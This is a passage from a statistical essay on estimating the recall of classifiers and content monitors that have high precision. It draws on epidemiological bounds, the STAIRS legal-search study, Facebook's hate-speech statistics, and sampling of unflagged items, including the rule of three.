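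The choice of assumptions mattered because some commentators were suggesting that COVID-19 was about as deadly as influenza. With data up to April 24, Manski and Molinari's assumptions imply a death rate of at least 0.10% among infected Italians, which is close to figures for influenza. Stoye's imply a rate of at least 0.26%.

Stoye seems right that a limit on recall was the safer input for estimating infections, since the medical literature offered a way to check it. Manski and Molinari had also noted that a researcher could bound recall instead of predictive values. Manski argues, however, that patients and doctors need predictive values, since they know the test result and want to know whether the patient is ill. He adds that researchers usually measure a test's recall in special groups whose true status they can establish, then assume that it carries over to everyone else. Stoye accepts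 that recall may be lower among people without symptoms.

Stoye's solution can't be used to estimate a monitor's recall, because recall is the unknown. The test's recall in his calculation corresponds to how reliably reviewers recognise a positive when they see one, not how often the monitor flags one. The objection to Manski and Molinari's approach does apply here. If an operator assumes that between 0.1% and 1% of unflagged items are positives, the example monitor's recall must be between 48% and 90%. That assumption implies a base rate between 1.0% and 1.9%, and the operator needs a reason for it that doesn't depend on trusting the monitor.

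### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for estimating a base rate from an imperfect test. A classifier flags positives at the rate r and negatives at the rate f, so its flag rate is q = rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. In an earlier validation study, the same type of test detected 208 of 221 infections (94.1%) and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 people without HIV (3.1%). The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

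The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no HIV to a prevalence well above the uncorrected 5.3%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from a single false alarm among 32 people.

For a monitor, the formula is circular, because the operator wants the base rate in order to calculate recall but needs recall to calculate the base rate. With a flag rate q of 1% and a false-alarm rate f of 0.1%, a recall r of 90% gives a base rate of 1.0%, a recall of 30% gives 3.0%, and a recall of 10% gives 9.1%. The formula allows all three, since it rules out only combinations that would put the base rate below zero or above 100%. Edwards and colleagues point out that this limits which values of r and f can go together. When f is below q, recall must be at least q, or 1% here, which is the same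 limit that followed from assuming better-than-chance flagging.

Researchers have recently used the formula to correct for errors made by language models that grade other models' output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates r and f from a human-labelled calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r is close to f, because the denominator is then close to zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe the extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. An automated quality check on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If r and f are both zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and any base rate fits.

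Another weakness of calibration is that it treats some reference as the truth. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, examines a rapid COVID-19 antigen test that its manufacturer had compared with PCR, the laboratory test. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR detected. If PCR detects only 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure applies if the antigen test missed every infection that PCR missed, which is 10% of the total, plus 15.4% of the remaining 90%. Human labels can have the same defect if the labellers miss the same cases as the monitor.

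### Sensitivity to the false-alarm rate

There is a way out of the circle on paper. The operator already knows precision, and precision, the flag rate and the false-alarm rate together determine the base rate. The wrong flags make up q(1 − p) of all items. They also make up f(1 − π), since the classifier flags a share f of the negatives. Setting the two equal gives

1 − π = q(1 − p) / f

This needs no estimate of recall. For the example monitor, q(1 − p) is 0.1%, so the base rate depends only on f.

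| False-alarm rate, f | Base rate, π | Recall, r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101% | 1.0% | 91% |
| 0.102% | 2.0% | 46% |
| 0.103% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.105% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 0.110% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.200% | 50% | 1.8% |

Raising the false-alarm rate f from 0.00101 to 0.00105 lowers the calculated recall from 91% to 19%. The method calculates the share of positives by subtracting the share of negatives from 1, so a 1% error in f shifts the result by about one percentage point. That error would be tolerable if half of all items were positives, but when positives are rare, it is as large as the base rate.

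The operator would need about ten million known negatives to measure f closely enough to separate those two values, with a 95% margin of error of half the gap between them. The monitor in the example read only 100,000 items. Small errors in the reviews distort the recall estimate just as much. If f is exactly 0.00105, the calculated recall is 19% when reviewers judge 100 of the flags to be wrong and 94% when they judge 104 to be wrong.

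Even perfect reviews and an exactly known long-run false-alarm rate wouldn't be enough to estimate recall accurately, because the number of false alarms varies by chance between batches. When the expected number is about 100, the standard deviation is about 10, which is more than twice the four false alarms that separate a recall of 19% from one of 94%.

An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, ran into the same difficulty early in the pandemic. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives a combined estimate of 0.5% for the test's false-alarm rate, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.2%. The top of that interval equals the survey team's revised estimate of prevalence before weighting for demographics, so false alarms could have been about as common as infections. One reanalysis put prevalence between 0.27% and 3.21%, and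 another put it between 0% and 2.1%. Across the first of those ranges, estimates of the share of infections the county had confirmed would differ by a factor of about twelve.

### Priors on the base rate

A Bayesian analysis replaces hard limits on the base rate with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values before the data are seen. An operator with little idea of the base rate's order of magnitude might use a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each doubling, so the base rate is as likely to be between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%.

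Suppose the operator adopts this prior for base rates from 0.9%, the lowest consistent with the number of correct flags, up to 90%. Recall is 0.9% divided by the base rate, so it is also log-uniform, from 1% to 100%, with a median of 10%. If the operator is confident that the base rate is at most 3%, the prior covers only 0.9% to 3%, and the median recall rises to about 55%. The table also gives results for uniform priors, which spread probability evenly over the same base rates.

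| Prior on the base rate | Median recall | Middle 90% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.9% to 90% | 10% | 1.3% to 79% |
| Uniform, 0.9% to 90% | 2.0% | 1.1% to 17% |
| Log-uniform, 0.9% to 3% | 55% | 32% to 94% |
| Uniform, 0.9% to 3% | 46% | 31% to 90% |

Over the wide range, an operator who instead spread probability evenly over recall, from 1% to 100%, would get a median of about 50%. This is five times the median under the other prior, although both priors sound neutral. With a limit of 3%, the shape of the prior matters much less, and most of the information comes from the limit.

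The prior continues to matter here however many flags are reviewed, whereas in most Bayesian estimation its influence shrinks as data accumulate. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) explains why by splitting the prior into two parts. The first covers quantities that the data can reveal, which for a monitor are the shares of correct and incorrect flags. The second covers the base rate given those shares. Reviewing flags updates only the first part.

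If the monitor read 100 million items at the same flag rate and precision, it would raise a million flags and reviewers would confirm 900,000. The operator would know the 0.9% figure almost exactly, but under the first prior in the table the median recall would still be 10%, and the middle 90% would still run from 1.3% to 79%. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves more generally that, with enough data, the posterior settles on the identified range and the prior alone determines how probability is spread inside it.

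The argument for using a prior anyway is that people often know more than a range can express. An operator may think that a base rate of 3% is unlikely and one of 10% very unlikely, but not be willing to rule out either. Setting a hard limit either discards that knowledge or overstates it. The same paper counts the use of such information as an advantage of the traditional Bayesian approach, and Stoye suggests priors as an option for people who are comfortable adding more information.

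Manski and Molinari argue for reporting ranges because they think it misguided to publish point estimates that depend on poorly justified assumptions. They also criticize the common practice of giving several estimates under different strong assumptions, since all of those assumptions may be unrealistic. A median recall of 10% looks like a measurement, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the reviews are equally consistent with 2% or 50%.

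One compromise, which Stoye mentions, is to use a set of priors and report how much the answer varies across them. Another is to assign probabilities to where the ends of the range lie, but not to where the true value falls between them. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) does this without any prior on the unknown quantity itself, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such an analysis converges on the true range. For a monitor with many reviewed flags, the ends of the range are already known almost exactly, so the second approach would add little.

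The choice can change a decision. Suppose the operator is sure that the base rate is at most 3%, so the monitor missed between 0 and 2,100 positives. A second review would catch all of them, but would cost as much as the harm from 1,000 misses. Under the log-uniform prior, the expected number of misses is about 840, so the review isn't worth its cost. Manski mostly uses a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice. This rule favours the review, because skipping it could lose the equivalent of 1,100 misses (if there were 2,100), while doing it could waste at most the equivalent of 1,000 (if there were none).

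Neither answer is wrong, but an operator who publishes only the result of the first calculation hides the reason for it. When publishing a recall figure, it makes sense to give the range first, along with the limit on the base rate behind it, and then any prior and what it implies. Readers who disagree with the prior can then substitute their own.

### Positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers face a related problem when they have some confirmed positives and many unlabelled items. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of predicting diabetes from health insurance records. Some patients have a recorded diagnosis, but the others include many people with undiagnosed diabetes, so counting them all as healthy would be wrong.

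The method assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Hidden positives should therefore be spread through the classifier's ranking in the same way as the known ones, so the share of known positives above the threshold estimates recall. To estimate precision and the false-alarm rate as well, the researcher has to know what share of the unlabelled items are positive. That share can't be determined from the unlabelled items alone, but for diabetes it can come from published medical statistics.

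Claesen and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 items whose true labels they knew, keeping the labels of only 1,000 positives. When they supplied the correct share of hidden positives, about 49%, the estimated curves closely followed the true ones. The estimated precision was sensitive to errors in that share. In another example, the share determined which of two classifiers looked better. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the first scored 73.2% and the second 72.5% if there were no hidden positives, but the first scored 74.7% and the second 75.5% if 10% of the unlabelled items were positives.

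A monitor's confirmed flags break the method's main assumption because they are all above the threshold. Using them would give a recall estimate of 100%, which is another case of verification bias. Positives found in some other way, such as through user complaints, would suit the method better, provided that people are as likely to complain about misbehaviour the monitor misses as about misbehaviour it flags.

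## High precision with low recall in practice

High precision is algebraically compatible with very low recall. The best-known evidence that the two occur together in practice, even when people are trying hard to find everything, comes from a late-1970s test of a legal search system, published by Blair and Maron (1985) in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*.

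### The STAIRS experiment

STAIRS was an IBM program that searched the text of documents for words and combinations of words. A company defending a lawsuit used it to search just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later disclosed that the city of San Francisco was suing the contractors who had built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, with $237 million at stake. Each search acted as a classifier. It flagged the documents it retrieved, and the positives were all the documents relevant to the request.

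Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into queries and sent the results to the lawyer who had written it. The lawyer graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for any number of further searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than that.

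Blair and Maron calculated precision directly from the lawyers' grades. To estimate recall, they drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded these samples too, without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests this way and used the other 11 to check the sampling and look for bias in the grading.

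Precision averaged 79%, and recall averaged 20%. Only one of the 40 searches reached 75% recall, although the lawyers believed that all of them had.

*Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reprinted the results for each request. Nine searches returned only relevant documents, a precision of 100%. Their recall was 2.8%, 4.1%, 4.7%, 7.0%, 10.6%, 12.5%, 12.8%, 13.4% and 18.9%, an average of 9.6%, which is about half the average for all 40 searches. The one search that met the lawyers' target had a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 78.7%, so a lawyer looking only at the results could hardly have told it apart from the search with 2.8% recall. The least precise search, at 19.6%, found half the relevant documents. Across all 40 searches, the correlation between precision and recall works out at about −0.19, so precision accounts for less than 4% of the variation in recall.

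Most requests had between 100 and 200 relevant documents. For a request with 150, the lawyers' average search would have retrieved 38 documents, 30 of them relevant. The other 120 relevant documents would have been among nearly 40,000 unretrieved ones, so about one in 333 unretrieved documents would have been relevant, an omission rate of 0.3%. For those 30 documents to be 75% of the relevant documents, the omission rate would have had to be about one in 4,000.

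### Why the searches missed so much

A single common word could retrieve more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required additional words until the results were few enough to read. Each added word removed irrelevant documents, but also relevant ones that didn't contain it. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with a query that requires five words. They assume that the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word and that a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If all ten events are independent, the query retrieves a relevant document with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

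The missed documents also differed from the ones the searches found. One request concerned an accident, and the query used that word along with several relevant names. People who criticised the event in writing called it an accident, but those who had been involved in it, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Another query looked for "trap correction", which had at least four other names in the files. Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these terms and stopped only because they ran out of time.

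Average recall was higher for vital documents, at 48.2%, although the lawyers had said they needed all of them. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples found any vital documents. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that both missed, the average falls to 32.6%.

### Why the recall figures are upper limits

Blair and Maron looked for missed documents by working outward from the original query. If it required the terms A, B, C and D, they sampled from documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then from those with other combinations, including pairs and single terms. A query with four terms gives 14 such sets, which don't overlap and contain no documents that the original query retrieved. Blair and Maron also widened the sets with synonyms. They used this method because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests,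 which made sampling the whole collection impractical. When they tried that as a check, they found no missed documents.

The estimates left out relevant documents outside these sets, which made the total number of relevant documents too small and recall too high. Each estimate is therefore an upper bound, apart from sampling error. Blair and Maron wrote that they might not have found even half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, a search with an estimated recall of 20% had an actual recall of 11%.

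### Whether the lawyers confused precision with recall

The lawyers saw results that were 79% relevant and believed they had found over 75% of the relevant documents, which looks like the inverse fallacy. Blair and Maron tested this explanation. If the lawyers were judging recall by precision, they should have stopped early when the first set of results had high precision. The requests on which they stopped after the first set had an average precision of 85.4%, compared with 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

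Blair later reported two observations that count against the explanation. Lawyers sometimes asked for more searching when precision was already above 75%, and even when it was 100%. In other searches, precision dropped sharply as the work went on, but the lawyer was still satisfied at the end. Blair concluded that the reason for the lawyers' overconfidence was more complex.

The statistical test was weak, though, because it compared one group of requests with a total that included the same group. The requests that needed substantial revision had an average precision of 62.1%, 23 points below the average for those that needed none. But this gap is hard to interpret, since further searching tends to lower precision. The experiment does not show whether the lawyers specifically confused precision with recall.

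Blair's preferred explanation is the "fallacy of abundance", a term from the information scientist Don Swanson. People who find plenty of material on a subject tend to think that little remains to be found. The STAIRS lawyers had an unusually good chance of avoiding this, because they and the paralegals had chosen every document in the collection over a year. Sometimes they remembered more relevant documents than a search had found and kept searching, but by the end they always believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

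### The dispute over full-text search

Blair and Maron concluded more broadly that full-text search was unlikely to work well on any large collection. They favoured manual indexing, in which people assign subject terms to each document. Salton, who had published favourable results on automatic searching, rejected that conclusion in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He accepted the STAIRS measurements but thought they showed a good system used for narrow searches.

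His main evidence came from MEDLARS, a manually indexed service run by the US National Library of Medicine. An evaluation in the 1960s had tested it with about 300 queries on more than 700,000 documents.

| Searches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| STAIRS, average | 79% | 20% |
| MEDLARS, narrow searches | 80% | 19% |
| MEDLARS, average | 50% | 58% |
| MEDLARS, broad searches | 20% | 89% |

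The narrow MEDLARS searches performed almost exactly as STAIRS had. Salton argued that STAIRS users could also trade precision for recall by broadening their queries. Broad MEDLARS searches returned only 500 to 600 documents, although Blair and Maron had predicted that broad searches of a large collection would return too many to read. Salton also cited a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, in which automatic searches of titles and abstracts had a recall of 78% and manual indexing had 56%. He complained that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with a manually indexed system or with a smaller collection.

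Blair and Maron published a point-by-point response in 1990, and Blair defended the study again in 1996. He acknowledged that they had never measured a manually indexed system, though he doubted that its recall would have been much worse than 20%. An engineer had spent 18 months building a thesaurus to broaden STAIRS searches automatically, but it led to no relevant documents that plain searching had missed.

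Blair argued more generally that an evaluator who searches less thoroughly for missed documents finds fewer of them and therefore reports a higher recall. He had already criticised the MEDLARS evaluation on these grounds before Salton's article appeared. He also considered 20% recall a best case for STAIRS, because the lawyers knew the collection so well and because IBM used the same lawyers and paralegals to demonstrate the product to potential customers.

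Salton was right that the experiment couldn't show manual indexing to be better, and one lawsuit with two lawyers is a narrow basis for a claim about all full-text search. But his evidence strengthens the case against inferring recall from precision, because MEDLARS combined 80% precision with 19% recall under a different indexing method. If Blair's criticism of the evaluation is correct, the true recall was even lower. Neither side suggested that the lawyers could have worked out from the documents they retrieved how many they had missed.

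### Facebook's proactive rate

Facebook has published a statistic that is even easier to mistake for recall. Its "proactive rate" is the share of the content it removed that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, Facebook reported a rate of 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 (*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, 2020) and over 97% by October 2021 (Rosen, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, 2021).

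That same month, internal documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave a very different impression. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes a 2021 internal study that estimated Facebook might act on "as little as 3-5% of hate". Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries part of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that had generated 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech. A senior engineer had put the figure at 2% in 2019 and thought it would be very difficult to raise it above 10–20% without a major change of strategy.

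A share of posts and a share of views can differ considerably, since a few posts may attract most of the views. On either measure, however, the low figure is consistent with the high one. Let A be the number of violating posts that Facebook found and removed before anyone reported them, B the number it removed after a report, and M the number it never removed. Then

proactive rate = A / (A + B)

share of violating posts removed = (A + B) / (A + B + M)

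Only the second formula includes M, the number of missed posts. In the table, which uses invented numbers, Facebook correctly removes 1,000 posts, 970 of them before anyone reported them.

| Violating posts left up, M | Proactive rate | Share of violating posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |
| 19,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 32,333 | 97% | 3% |

The proactive rate resembles recall distorted by verification bias. It isn't precision, because it doesn't measure how many removals were correct. If all the removals are correct, the rate is the share of known violating posts that Facebook found first, and the only misses it includes are posts that users reported and Facebook then removed. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would be 100%.

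The rate can therefore rise without any improvement in detection. Suppose a platform removes 236 posts it found itself and 764 that users reported, for a proactive rate of 23.6%. If it instead acts on only 7 of those reports, the rate rises to 97%, even though it removes only about a quarter as many posts. This alone can't explain Facebook's rise, since the company also said better AI had allowed it to remove more hate speech over time. But the documents seen by the Journal show that in 2019 it cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made the technology look more successful in the public statistics than it was.

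Journalists have misread the rate as well. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reports the company as saying that AI removes more than 97% of "content deemed hateful or dangerous". Rosen's figure was a share of the content Facebook had removed. If it were a share of all hateful content, it would mean that the company missed less than 3%.

### Prevalence

In response to the leaks, Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that the best measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence was 0.05%, or 5 views per 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) gives the first published figure as 10 to 11 views per 10,000.

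He also objected to judging the company by removals alone. When Facebook's systems flag a post as possible hate speech, but with too little confidence to remove it, the company may show it to fewer people. That reduces harm but doesn't count as a removal. Measuring views makes sense for judging harm, because a hateful post does more damage when more people see it.

Prevalence still doesn't give the share of hate speech that Facebook catches. It resembles an omission rate, weighted by views, and can be low because the company removes most hate speech or because little of what people view would be hate speech even without removals. The published figure of 5 views in 10,000 is consistent with removals having cut prevalence from about 5.2, by preventing 4% of the hate-speech views that would otherwise have occurred, or from about 167, by preventing 97%.

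Axios' *Whistleblower says Facebook chooses profits over public safety* (2021) sets the 3–5% estimate next to the 0.05% figure. The two are compatible because the first is a share of hate speech and the second, prevalence, is a share of everything people view. A low prevalence can also represent a very large number of views. *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reports an Anti-Defamation League estimate that daily users saw more than half a trillion posts containing hate speech a year.

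The fall in prevalence is better evidence of progress than the proactive rate, but it doesn't show what caused the progress. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of it. If removed posts accounted for only 3–5% of hate-speech views, removals could not have halved prevalence unless those posts would otherwise have attracted far more views. Showing suspect posts to fewer people may have reduced prevalence more than removals did, and users may also have posted less hate speech.

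Global figures can also hide large differences between countries. One internal researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of hate speech in Afghanistan, according to CBS News. Facebook called the leaked research a "curated selection" that didn't fairly represent its work. But Rosen's reply gave no alternative estimate of the share of hate speech the company removed.

To calculate that share in views, Facebook would need to know how many people would have seen the removed posts, which nobody can observe directly. A share of posts, like the estimate for Reddit's moderators, is easier to calculate because it requires only the number of violating posts removed and an estimate of how many are still up.

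## Sampling the items a classifier did not flag

The most direct way to find out what a classifier missed is to label a random sample of the items it did not flag. The share of positives in that sample estimates the omission rate, and this requires no assumption about the base rate or how the classifier fails. However, when positives are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time labeling negatives.

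### From a sample to a recall estimate

The example monitor flagged 1,000 of 100,000 items, 900 of them correctly. Suppose reviewers draw 3,000 of the 99,000 unflagged items at random and find three positives.

1. The estimated omission rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.
2. Applied to all 99,000 unflagged items, that rate gives about 99 missed positives.
3. Estimated recall is 900/(900 + 99), or 90%.
4. An exact 95% confidence interval for three positives in 3,000 runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, or from 20 to 289 missed positives. Recall is therefore between 76% and 98%.

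The upper bound on the omission rate gives the lower bound on recall. Before sampling, recall could have been anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. The 3,000 labels narrow that range considerably, but the monitor could still be missing one positive in four or one in fifty.

### The rule of three

If reviewers find no positives in the sample, the same steps give a recall of 100%, which nobody should believe. A short derivation shows what a clean sample does establish. If the omission rate is e, each sampled item is a negative with probability 1 − e, and all n of them are negatives with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

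(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

e ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a random sample of n unflagged items contains no positives, the omission rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the sample would have contained at least one positive more than 95% of the time. A sample of 3,000 with no positives therefore puts the omission rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 for the omission rate e, using the fact that ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small.

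Setting 3/n equal to the omission rate that a given recall requires, pq(1 − r)/(r(1 − q)), gives the number of clean items needed to support that recall:

n ≈ 3r(1 − q) / (pq(1 − r))

The table applies the formula to monitors with 90% precision.

| Recall to support | Clean items needed, q = 1% | Clean items needed, q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330 | 33,000 |
| 80% | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
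| 95% | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 99% | 33,000 | 3.3 million |

A monitor that flags a hundredth as often needs a hundred times as many labels, because each miss lowers its recall more. The right-hand column assumes a very large stream of items. The earlier monitor, which raised 10 flags in 100,000 items, left only 99,990 unflagged, too few for a sample of 300,000. Two misses would put its recall below 90%. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of them, reviewers would have to read about 78% of the unflagged items.

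Whether it is practical to label this many items depends on reading speed. The annotator who labelled Reddit comments for Wei and colleagues got through about 600 an hour. At that rate, 3,000 items would take 5 hours and 300,000 would take 500 hours. Long records of an AI system's activity would take more time per item.

A good monitor can easily fail this test. If its recall is exactly 90%, a sample of 3,000 contains no positives only one time in twenty. A monitor with 97.5% recall fails about half the time, and passing nine times in ten requires a recall of about 99.6%. An operator can allow for a few positives by drawing a larger sample. Supporting 90% recall at a flag rate of 1% takes about 4,700 items if one is positive, 6,200 if two are and 7,700 if three are. The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because extending the sample whenever the result disappoints, and stopping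 when it looks good, gives the monitor several chances to pass.

### Confidence intervals for recall

When there are too many flagged items to review, operators have to sample those as well, so the number of relevant items flagged and the number missed are both estimates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies this case for document searches.

Estimates of recall from small samples can be far too high. For example, if a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it did not retrieve, its recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 documents from each group, their estimates of recall average 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, so the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have a perverse incentive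 to take a small sample of unretrieved documents, because it is less likely to include a relevant one.

The usual interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, doesn't help here. When the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval for recall has zero width at 100%. In simulations modelled on legal searches, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true recall only 86% of the time.

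Webber's recommended method starts from a weak prior for each group, equivalent to having seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, and updates it with the sample. It then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible totals, one for each group, calculates recall for every pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. In the same simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. They were also wider, averaging 28 percentage points against 23.

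That 95% is an average over many situations. When someone needs a guarantee in every situation, Webber says, they need an exact method. The difference can matter near a threshold. For the example monitor with a clean sample of 3,000, the recommended method puts the lower end of the 95% interval for recall at about 92%, and an exact two-sided interval puts it at about 88%. (The rule of three gives 90% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

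### Samples in legal document review

Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents to the other side have used such samples for years, and call the omission rate "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, early practitioners settled on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The paper calls this an "odd fixation" on the number. One later rule for ending a review kept 2,399 as a constant in its formula, although the rule involved no random sample.

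A margin of 2 points is far too loose when positives are rare. If 2% of the example monitor's unflagged items were positives, it would have missed 1,980 positives and its recall would be 31%. But that margin is the worst case, for an elusion rate near 50%, and the interval calculated from the sample's result can be much narrower. If all 2,399 documents in the sample were irrelevant, the rule of three would put elusion below 0.13%, which for the example monitor means a recall of at least 88%.

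Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. That means sampling about 38,500 documents when 1% are relevant. If reviewers have already checked everything the search retrieved, they need to sample only the rest, which roughly halves the sample size when recall is near 50%.

Reviewers can read fewer documents if they only need to check that recall is high enough. In the "target method", which the same paper describes, they sample the whole collection at random until they have found 10 relevant documents, and hide these from the software that ranks documents for review. The main review stops when it has found all 10 again. The chance that a review finds all 10 before reaching 70% recall is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. When 1% of documents are relevant, reviewers have to read about 1,000 documents to find the initial 10.

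In 2009 the Legal Track of TREC, a series of public search evaluations, only sparsely sampled the documents that no team had retrieved, so a few undiscovered relevant documents in that group could have represented many misses. For one team with an estimated recall of 78%, the textbook interval ran from 49% to an impossible 107%. Webber's recommended method gave 45% to 93%. For another estimate, of 87%, the textbook interval was a narrow 83% to 90%, while Webber's was 62% to 88%.

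### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged items

Yahoo Mail had to decide how to split a labelling budget between flagged and unflagged emails. Its classifiers sort email into categories such as travel and invoices, and staff wanted to measure their precision and recall to within 5 points, as often as every two weeks. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives an illustrative random sample of 5,000 emails. The classifier flagged 160, of which 138 were correct, and missed 108 positives among the other 4,840. Precision is 86.3%, give or take 5.3 points, and recall is 56.1%, give or take 6.2.

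They recommend sampling the two groups separately and labelling more flagged emails than a random sample would contain. For recall, they prove that there is a best split. In the notation used here, the best number of flagged labels per unflagged label is

√( [e / (1 − e)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] )

which is the square root of the odds that an unflagged item is a positive, divided by the odds that a flagged one is. In the Yahoo example this comes to about 6 flagged emails for every 100 unflagged, nearly twice their natural share. With a similar split, about 4,600 labels meet both accuracy targets.

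Shang and colleagues' formulas also show that the unequal split barely improves the recall estimate. Most of the reduction in recall's margin of error comes from counting the flags in all incoming email instead of estimating the flag rate from the sample. With 5,000 labels in their natural proportions, using the known flag rate reduces that margin from 6.2 points to 4.8. Moving to the best split reduces it by less than another tenth of a point. The best split does reduce the margin for precision, from 5.3 points to 4.0, so Shang and colleagues treat better precision estimates as the main benefit.

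When misses are rarer, an even larger share of the labels should go to unflagged items. At 90% precision and an omission rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 95 unflagged items to label for each flagged one. An operator who has reviewed every flagged item already knows the precision and should use the rest of the labeling budget on unflagged items.

### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

Online platforms may need to sample unflagged items to produce the accuracy indicators that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, though the Act doesn't define accuracy. Under Article 15, platforms must publish these indicators at least once a year, along with a description of their automated tools, the tools' purposes and any safeguards. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months.

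Accuracy, taken literally, is the share of all decisions that are correct. Wei and colleagues built a simple filter to show why that is a poor measure. They used 1.7 million comments from an archive of news-site discussions. At least 10 people had rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them said it was. By that standard, 5.9% of the comments were toxic. The filter removed any comment containing one of 10 keywords.

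| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments removed | 57,000 |
| Precision | 58% |
| Recall | 33% |
| Omission rate | 4.1% |
| Accuracy | nearly 95% |

The filter did not remove two-thirds of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate, because 94.1% of the comments weren't toxic.

The legal argument for reading "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act as precision and recall starts with the EU's AI Act, which also requires "accuracy". EU lawyers can interpret a term in one law by looking at related laws. Expert guidelines that inspired the AI Act say that literal accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure, and mention false positives and false negatives as alternatives. This allows other measures but doesn't settle which to use. The case for precision and recall comes from the fundamental rights that the Digital Services Act has to balance. Wrongly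 removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, and precision measures the share of removals that were correct. Leaving up discriminatory content fails the right to non-discrimination, and recall measures how much of that content the platform catches. A single combined score would hide whether a platform removes too much or too little.

The second part is more convincing, and it also involves a third right, the platforms' freedom to conduct business. A reporting duty therefore mustn't impose a disproportionate burden on them. Estimating recall can require many labels, so Wei and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the number.

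### Stratified sampling

To draw a stratified sample, the operator scores every unflagged item with a second classifier and sorts the items into bins by score. Reviewers label a random sample from each bin. The operator multiplies the share of positives in each sample by the size of its bin, then adds the results to estimate how many positives the first classifier missed.

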